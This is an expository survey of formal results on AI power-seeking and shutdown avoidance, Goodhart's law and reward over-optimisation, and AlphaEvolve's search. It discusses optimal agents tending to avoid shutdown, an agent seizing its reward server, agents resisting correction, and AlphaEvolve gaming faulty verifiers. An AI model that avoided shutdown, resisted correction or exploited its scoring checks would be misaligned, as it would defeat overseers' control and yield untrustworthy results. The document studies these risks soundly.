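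Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a version they could prove without assuming any such instincts. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another (possibly by chance), and a reward for being in each state. The agent sees which state it is in and follows an optimal policy.

Suppose a self-driving van comes to a fork. The left road ends in a scrapyard, where the van shuts down for good. The right road leads to a roundabout, from which it can go to any of three depots and stay there forever. The van maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the time it spends on the road doesn't matter. If the rewards at the scrapyard and the three depots are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so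 turning right is optimal with probability 3/4. With 999 depots, the probability would be 99.9%.

Shutting down is one of four outcomes in this example, so it is the best one only a quarter of the time, even though the van has no instinct for survival.

The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and the highest number lands on the scrapyard in 6 of them and on a depot in 18. The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is called its orbit. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues applies when the long-run outcomes available on the right include a copy of those available on the left, after swapping the names of some states, and the outcomes on each side don't overlap with the others. In every orbit, turning right is then the only optimal choice at least as often as turning left is.

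They define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over a distribution of reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect when it discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest to an amount per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the scrapyard has a power of 1/2, because the van has to take whatever reward is there. The roundabout has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. (This matches the probability above only because the distribution is uniform.)

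In Pac-Man, if a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Turner and colleagues replace the game's usual score with arbitrary rewards for states, and show that staying alive is still optimal for most of these rewards. Since shutdown usually means entering a state that the agent can't leave, they conclude that agents maximising average reward will tend to avoid shutdown.

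This result depends on the long horizon. If the van maximised only the reward at its next stop, it would compare the scrapyard with the roundabout, and each would be better half the time.

An action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions going to the more powerful state is a detour. The definition of power can also overstate what a real agent could do. It implies that a person who has yet to choose a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues fix this by averaging over the policies the agent knows how to find, so that it can gain power by learning.

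Power in this sense means having options, which an agent might have without controlling anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from other agents. They also say their theorems don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power, because real tasks are rarely fully observable and learned policies are rarely optimal.

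### Decision-makers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if every parameter that makes it favour $A$ can be rearranged into one that makes it favour $B$. Suppose each parameter that favours $A$ can be rearranged into $n$ different parameters that favour $B$, and no two parameters that favour $A$ lead to the same one. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given parameter, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$.

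In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that picks the highest value gets the ghost in two of them and a fruit in the other four. But the procedure need not maximise anything. It could be a dial with six settings, where the first sends the player to the ghost and the other five lead to a fruit. A procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

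Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room. Changing the rewards for items could not make it leave, so in this respect it wasn't retargetable. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and one of the others a sword. If each item has a different positive reward and the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave.

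Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will usually be more retargetable, because they can find and reach more outcomes. If so, the fact that weak systems don't seek power is poor evidence that strong ones won't. A general-purpose optimiser is retargetable almost by definition, since its user can supply any scoring function.

The theorem predicts survival only for procedures that choose actions by their eventual outcomes. Suppose the player in the temple will die unless it climbs down the ladder immediately. If the parameter rewards final screens, most rearrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more screens. If the parameter rewards only the first action, climbing down is one of five possible actions, and four out of five rearrangements lead to the player's death. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting by first action less worrying,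 but also less useful.

### From counting objectives to forecasting behaviour

Inferring "probably" from "most reward functions" is open to the same objection as the No Free Lunch theorems. Both results count every arrangement of the scores equally, although nobody would choose most of them. If the firm rewards the van for parcels delivered, swapping the scrapyard's reward with a depot's produces a bizarre objective. Turner and colleagues similarly note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection applies only to using the theorems as forecasts.

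However, the forecast may be stronger if we count only the objectives that people would actually write. People build machines to get things done, and a scrapped van can't make deliveries. Shutting down would probably be the best outcome for far fewer than a quarter of the objectives a courier might write, unless the courier deliberately rewarded shutting down.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires give each possible world a value. These values are independent, and their probability distributions are symmetric around the same average. In any single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If only one act gains resources, that alone gives no reason to expect her to choose it.

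With three or more acts, a bias appears. If the values are also normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of act $A$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two results and 0.5 for an even chance of four. An uncertain act averages over several worlds and so tends to be mediocre, while a certain one is more often very good or very bad. The best of several acts is therefore more likely to be one that leaves less to chance. The effect can be mild: in Gallow's illustration, three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He doesn't think that better technology or cognition generally makes the future more certain, and suspects that it may do the opposite.

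When one decision leads to another, Gallow finds two more biases. Sia tends to keep her current desires. In his simplest case, keeping them lets her choose between two outcomes later, while changing them commits her to a third. If the three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. She also tends to choose options that leave her more choices later. If she can take a prize today or wait for a series of others, she will probably wait, because she compares today's prize with the best of the rest. This is essentially the same case as the van at the fork, so Gallow and Turner agree on this point.

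They disagree about what it means. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, she will probably play, because that branch contains more possible choices. So preferring to keep options open is different from preferring to stay alive. Gallow also distinguishes having something from trying to get it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources would only slow her down.

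He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. One of his reasons is that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still probably won't choose it.

None of this contradicts the power-seeking theorems. Gallow disputes the inference from a bias to a catastrophe, and he seems right that the theorems are not enough to support it. His roulette example is a less convincing guide to shutdown, because it depends on the safe option ending the game. For a machine that people might switch off, the game usually ends when it is switched off. The billionaire and the milk also depend on high costs and short deadlines, which is consistent with the van's indifference when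 it looks only one stop ahead.

Gallow sets aside two further doubts that bear more directly on trained systems. A machine might perform tasks without having desires, and one trained for a task might be much more likely to want to do that task than to have a random goal. Turner and Tadepalli's argument also needs a link between the reward that developers choose and the goals that training produces. They call their account of that link speculation, and whether trained networks maximise reward is a question for experiments. These doubts are about how the theorems apply, so counting reward functions cannot settle them.

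Counting is unnecessary when the objective is known. Christiano's two-call agent took over the reward server only when its horizon was long enough to make that worthwhile. If the objective in the same world were instead to deliver one parcel by noon, taking over the server would only delay the delivery.

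## What happens when an incomplete measure is pushed to its maximum

Driving time may be a good guide to how well a route serves the courier's firm, as long as nobody uses it to choose routes. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

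Under either version, pushing the measure further might bring no more benefit, or it might destroy what the user cares about. Researchers have proved theorems about both outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on how the measure's errors are related to the goal.

### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four types. The regressional type occurs whenever a measure is inexact, because selecting options that score highly also favours those whose scores are too high by luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but less well than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both claims seem right, since Bayes' rule can correct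 the forecast of how well the tall players will do but can't identify which shorter candidates would play better.

The extremal type occurs when optimisation reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so someone who learned the pattern near the ground would choose badly among much greater heights. *Embedded Agency* considers this type harder to anticipate because the change often comes with little or no warning.

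In the causal type, raising the score on the measure doesn't bring the goal any closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. A system that learns to make its answers longer will then not make them any better.

The adversarial type involves another party with different aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

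Choosing from a fixed list is enough to produce the first two types. The causal type requires an intervention, so it is a greater risk with an agent than with a system that only ranks options.

### Leaving out something that uses the same resources

The courier's score fails because it omits the lane beside the school. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such omissions when everything the user values competes for limited resources. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, each with a minimum value $b_i$, and the user's utility $U$ rises with each attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Once the resources run out, at $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The user gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases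 the proxy as far as it can.

If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Suppose the firm divides 10 hours of staff time a day between fast delivery ($a$ hours) and careful handling ($b$ hours). The true value is $\ln a + \ln b$, so each extra hour on either task is worth less than the one before. The objective is only $\ln a$.

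| $a$ | $b$ | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

As fast delivery increases from 1 to 5 hours, the objective and the true value rise together, so a trial over this range would show nothing wrong. By 9 hours the true value has fallen back to its 1-hour level. From 9.9 hours the objective can rise by only another 0.01, but each further tenfold cut in $b$ lowers the true value by about 2.3, and $b$ can be cut this way indefinitely.

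The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions for a loss this bad. For every $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below $u$. If this compactness condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level, provided that an attribute omitted from the proxy has a low enough minimum value. If the compactness condition fails, then for at least one incomplete proxy such a loss is not guaranteed.

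Both conditions matter in the example, which fits the model if the attributes are $\ln a$ and $\ln b$, since these have no floor. If the law required an hour of careful handling, the robot would stop at (9, 1) with a value of 2.20, no worse than when it started. If the true value were simply $a + b$, every split would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm. That case fails the compactness condition because $b$ could be traded for $a$ forever without loss.

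Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its owner values advertising income, good engagement, variety and a healthy community, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only income and engagement gives about 7.07 of each and zero of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A site that began at (1, 1, 7, 7) would improve from 16 to 20 and then fall to 14.1, which is worse than where it started. The loss is limited because none of the four can go below zero.

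### Three remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to make the robot hold all omitted attributes constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. In the staffing example, a robot that started at (1, 9) could then do nothing, since all ten hours are in use. From (1, 5) it could use the four spare hours to reach (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how difficult it is to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. (Penalties for side effects are attempts to do this.)

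A second remedy is to let the user replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, because it could do enormous damage before the first update. The plan with the best worst case is then to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only to raise those in the proxy. The user names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. An extra hour is worth about $1/a$ on delivery and $1/b$ on handling. At (1, 9), delivery is nine times as sensitive as handling, so the user names delivery and stops the robot at (5, 5). This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the user reacts, and does not interfere with the updates.

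Neither remedy necessarily reaches the best state on its own, but combining them does. At each step, the user names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if 12 hours are split (1, 4, 7) among three equally valuable tasks, the robot moves time from the third task to the first until the split is (4, 4, 4).

The last two remedies require the user to know how sensitive each attribute is, and so to have noticed every attribute that matters. They help a firm that knows what it values but can't put it all into one score.

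### Errors that happen to be large

Another group of theorems treats the error as random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the error. They model stronger optimisation as a higher threshold on $M$. A positive error means that the measure flatters an option. Readers have to check the sign, because Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use both this equation and $G = M + \xi$. With the second, a very large $\xi$ would belong to an option that the measure badly undervalues, and selecting for a high measure would tend to avoid it.

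An option can score very high on a measure because it is very good, because the measure's error is very large, or through some of each. Suppose that an option's score is its goal value plus an independent error, that goal values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an option scores 10. If the error has the same distribution, a goal value of 5 with an error of 5 is about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times more likely than a goal value of 0 with an error of 10. If the probability of large errors instead falls only as the fourth power of their size, the second combination is about 17,000 times more likely than the first. This is because an error of 10 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a goal value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a goal value of 0.

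The next table gives the average goal value of options at three scores. Both error distributions have a standard deviation of about 1.73. The heavy-tailed one is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density for large errors falls roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error's size.

| Score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
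| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed measure is the better guide, so a modest test might lead someone to prefer it. The difference between the measures is larger at equal optimisation pressure. If the user picks an option whose score only one in 3.5 million options would match or beat (nearly 22 bits), the score is 10 and the average goal value is 2.5 with normal error, compared with about 157 and below 0.03 with heavy-tailed error.

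Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result for independent errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average goal back to what it would be with no selection at all. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit. (Their proofs add some technical conditions on the tails.)

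This result is milder than the name "catastrophic Goodhart" suggests. An option with a higher true value needs less luck to pass any given threshold on the measure, so if the error is independent of the true value, the options that pass can't be worse on average than all the options together. In this case, optimisation can lose its benefits, but it can't make the average true value lower than it would be without optimisation.

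### Weak, strong and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine the correlation between the measure and the goal among the options that pass the threshold. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative.

Suppose an option's score is its goal value, between 0 and 1, plus an error, and the option passes if it scores at least 10. An option with a goal value of 1 then needs an error of at least 9, and one with a goal value of 0 needs at least 10. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the expected excess over any required level is 1, so both options average 11 when they pass, and the measure no longer distinguishes them. If the error follows a power law whose density falls as $x^{-3.5}$, the expected excess is two-thirds of the required level. The better option then averages 16 and the worse one 16.67, so the correlation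 between score and goal value is negative among passing options. If the error is standard normal, the expected excess shrinks as the required level rises, so the better option averages slightly more, about 10.11 compared with 10.10.

How much selection is safe therefore depends greatly on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all options. For normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule allows selection down to about the top one in 50 billion before the correlation fades. For power-law error, they warn against keeping less than the top 14%. The 14% figure isn't universal. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only at about the top one in 4 million.

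Majka and El-Mhamdi define the cases differently, mainly by the average goal as the threshold rises:

| Case | What happens to the measure and the goal |
|---|---|
| None | The correlation stays positive and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
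| Strong | The average goal approaches its minimum |

Independent normal errors are benign. The change in the definition of "strong Goodhart" matters most for a bounded goal with an independent power-law error. This case is strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative and the average goal value falls from its peak. It is only weak under the 2025 definition, because that average returns to its starting value, not its minimum. A claim that strong optimisation leads to "strong Goodhart" could therefore mean either that the benefits disappear or that the worst possible outcome follows.

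### When the error depends on the goal

Maximising the measure can push the goal below its starting average only if the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail at worse levels. Options that score extremely high on the measure are then mostly extremely bad, and their average value on the goal falls without limit as the measure rises.

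Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence between the goal and the error does little harm when the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In that case, the average goal still rises in proportion to the threshold. In their other example, the goal has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur with small values of the goal. With a threshold of 100, the average goal is about one ten-thousandth if the density of the error falls as the third power, and about one hundred-millionth if it falls as the fifth. The thinner tail therefore does more harm, the reverse of what one would expect from the results on independent errors.

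Light tails don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed goal, measured with an error that is also normal when the goal is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high measures then come almost entirely from options whose goal value is in that range. The paper gives the limit of the average goal value as 0, but it should be 1, because better options within the range need a smaller error to reach the same measure. With either limit, selection can't produce the unlimited gains that would be possible if the error were independent of the goal.

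The staffing example is worse. Its error is $\ln a - (\ln a + \ln b) = -\ln b$, which grows as the neglected task gets less time. If the ten hours are split at random, this error has an exponential tail, so it isn't heavy-tailed, and the objective can never exceed $\ln 10$. The true value still falls without limit as the neglected task's time approaches zero. Checking the tails would not have protected the firm, because an omitted feature that competes for resources produces the kind of dependence that the reassuring theorems exclude.

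El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest measure scored 986. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test based on users' past behaviour can miss how an algorithm will change their preferences.

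### The argument for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a paper they later revised, argue from these theorems that developers need a "principled limit" on optimising general-purpose AI. They start with the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their name for the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training is meant to minimise, $f^*$ the best possible function and $\hat f$ the trained model, then

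$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

The optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best model available. The estimation error comes from finite data. For example, a model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may fail to recognise an insect against a different background. The approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, but in practice all three are positive.

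This is correct but shows little on its own, since even a route planner half a second off the optimum violates the assumption. The size and kind of the error are more important. Falling short of the maximum can even be an advantage when the objective is wrong. In the staffing example, a robot that stopped at 5 hours of fast delivery would have a large optimisation error but produce the best possible result.

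The written objective also differs from what the developers intend. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write the true goal as a mathematical function, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point beforehand. They call the strong Goodhart regime a plausible default because the error could grow along any dimension that the objective leaves unconstrained. They add that, because of instrumental convergence, an agent whose goal has diverged from its developers' intent would benefit from resisting correction, so strong optimisation would lead to an irreversible loss of control.

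The tail theorems don't establish this conclusion. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. If the errors are independent, the worst outcome is a return to the starting average, so not knowing the shape of the tail is a poor reason to stop. Someone who thought the two errors in the earlier table equally likely would expect an average goal value of about 1.3 from selecting one in 3.5 million, compared with 0.9 from stopping at a score of 3. The case for stopping requires a dependent error and a very bad worst case. The omitted-feature model has both, but only where the floors are low, and whether they are low for a given AI system is an empirical question.

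People may also be able to observe a goal that nobody can write down. They can rate a sample of outputs during training, and stop training when their ratings level off but the score keeps rising. Experiments on reward models have found turning points of this kind. Stopping then helps if the damage appears gradually, the raters can recognise it, and the developers can undo it. Maier and colleagues worry about damage that can't be undone, and their case for that relies more on instrumental convergence than on Goodhart's law. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that earlier work on Goodhart's law, including the papers by Manheim and Garrabrant and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, doesn't directly address which models would be informative about extinction.

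If the breaking point really can't be located, developers also can't tell whether a given limit falls before it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so it can't improve beyond a certain point, but they give no figure for either. Their argument is best read as a case for giving up some performance as a precaution, because the possible loss is permanent. How much to give up depends on probabilities that the theorems don't provide.

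### What a limit could look like

Developers already use one kind of limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict people's ratings, and then train a language model to get a high reward $U$ without moving too far from the original model, $\pi_0$. The new policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the original. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the original's, averaged over the new model's outputs. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the original.

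Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from that model. Suppose rewards follow the t-distribution from the earlier table. The original model gets a reward above 1,000 about once in 900 million outputs. A policy that does so once in 100 outputs raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that gets a reward above a million once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003. Both policies otherwise behave like the original model, so the true value need not improve at all.

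This doesn't seem to happen with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for a divergence of more than 13. They caution that they searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and that light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Because researchers have still seen over-optimisation, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

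A bounded reward would rule out heavy tails, but the objective in the staffing example was bounded and still led to unlimited harm. Bounding the reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A different limit could cap how much more likely each output becomes. The first policy in the KL example made some outputs about 9 million times more likely than they were under the original model, but its average divergence was small because it rarely produced them. Quantilizers cap that multiple. One that samples from the top 1% of the base distribution can make no output more than 100 times more likely.

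## AlphaEvolve: a working optimiser for user-written scores

In mathematics, a score can sometimes match the intended goal exactly. For example, to prove that 593 equal balls can all touch a central ball of the same size in 11-dimensional space without overlapping, it is enough to list their positions, which a short program can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for answers like this. As with Christiano's box, the user can supply any score that a program can calculate. Unlike the box, AlphaEvolve is a real system, and the high-scoring answer it returns is not guaranteed to be the best possible.

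### How the search works

The user writes a starting program and a verifier. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives the example of packing $N$ equal circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the circles are as large as possible. The program proposes the centres, $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the verifier calculates the largest radius they allow:

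$$r = \min\Big(\min_i \{x_i,\ 1-x_i,\ y_i,\ 1-y_i\},\ \ \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{i<j} \|c_i - c_j\|\Big)$$

The first term keeps the circles inside the square, and the second keeps them from overlapping. Suppose the starting program puts two circles at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), which scores 0.25. A language model proposes an edit to the program, such as moving the centres to (0.29, 0.29) and (0.71, 0.71). The verifier runs the new program and scores it 0.29. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well, shows some of them to the language model, asks for new variants, and repeats. The language model can't edit the verifier. In Bérczi's experiments, a run typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates.

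Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025) why the system edits programs rather than the circles themselves. Many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, while the countless mediocre ones where hill climbing gets stuck often can't. Searching among programs therefore favours simple, structured answers, much as Everitt and colleagues' prior favours simple functions.

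The drawback is speed, since a call to a language model takes far longer than moving a circle. Georgiev and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by evolving programs that themselves search. Each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is the score of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. They also used a second mode, in which a program has to produce a construction for any size $n$ and the verifier averages its scores over many sizes.

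### What it can and cannot score

AlphaEvolve is general in that the same loop works on problems about balls, circles, sofas or software, as long as somebody can write the verifier. But Georgiev and colleagues say it isn't a general-purpose solver for all mathematical problems. It finds examples, and an example can settle only some questions. For instance, a list of positions proves that 593 balls can touch a central ball of the same size in 11 dimensions. Lowering the best known upper limit of 868 requires an argument about every possible arrangement, and the team had no verifier for that.

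Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also requires both finding a solution and proving that it is the best possible. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy layout uses 4,048 tiles, and the best uses 2,112. AlphaEvolve found the best kind of layout but couldn't prove that no layout uses fewer tiles. It also looked for counterexamples to several open conjectures and found none, which is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true.

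The score also has to give the search something to climb. One of the problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. (Earlier researchers had proved that they can.) The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch. But almost every arrangement has no exact contacts, so almost every arrangement would score the same, and the search would be like trying combinations on a lock. Two of these cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so Georgiev and colleagues used a penalty based on the distance $d_{ij}$ between each pair of axes:

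$$\sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2$$

If all 21 pairs miss by 0.1, the penalty is 0.21. If they all miss by 0.01, it is 0.0021, so the verifier can rank failed arrangements by how close they are to success. Using this score, AlphaEvolve reduced the penalty to about $10^{-23}$ in two hours, close enough for known methods to turn the arrangement into a proof. With eight cylinders, it could not get the penalty below 0.003, which suggests but does not prove that eight is impossible.

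Partial credit of this kind is fairly safe because the penalty is zero only when the cylinders touch. It changes the slope of the score but not the position of the best answer. Similarly, when Georgiev and colleagues packed copies of a shape into a larger copy of it, they made the penalty for overlaps steep enough that no arrangement with an overlap could be even a local optimum.

### Results on 67 problems

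Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported both successes and failures. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. In most cases the system rediscovered the best known answer, and in several it found a better one.

| Task | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
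| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Volume of a rigid object that can pass two corners in a 3D corridor (more is better) | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sum of every $d$-th term, for each $d$, stays between −2 and 2 (more is better) | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

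The hint in the last row was to try sequences that are nearly multiplicative. Hints mattered a great deal. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the published record until the team showed it code for a classical construction. Experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts. This fits Wolpert and Macready's argument that a search method has to suit its problem, because the language model partly adapts the search to the problem and the user adapts it further.

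The improvements were sometimes cheap. On one problem in analysis, a small language model beat the published bound for a few dollars. Mathematicians soon passed one of the new records using methods closer to the older ones. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system, with the language models of 2025, was good at finding results that were within reach of existing ideas but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea.

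The team believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial whose roots add up to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but to their surprise, the polynomials it found failed to rule out some of them. When the team inspected these polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of the roots adding up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

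### Loopholes in the verifier

In other runs, AlphaEvolve got high scores by exploiting faults in the verifier instead of solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". It is a form of specification gaming, which trained language models also show. Selection for a high score is enough to produce it, without any intention to cheat.

Many of the faults came from checking a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a verifier that tested only whole numbers would accept $(x - 0.25)(x - 0.75)$ as positive everywhere, even though it is negative at 0.5. Functions that violate the condition between sample points often score well, so the search tends to find them.

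This happened on the first problem the team tried. They wanted a function that overlaps heavily with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area, and they let AlphaEvolve propose any function. The verifier estimated the areas numerically. A simple method might add up the function's heights at points 0.01 apart and multiply by 0.01. A spike 100 high and 0.0001 wide has an area of 0.01, but if it stands on one of those points, the method counts it as 1. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the team's numerical method and got an impossibly high score. They didn't return to the problem, but said they would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step widths, which had worked on several related problems and doesn't require changing the score.

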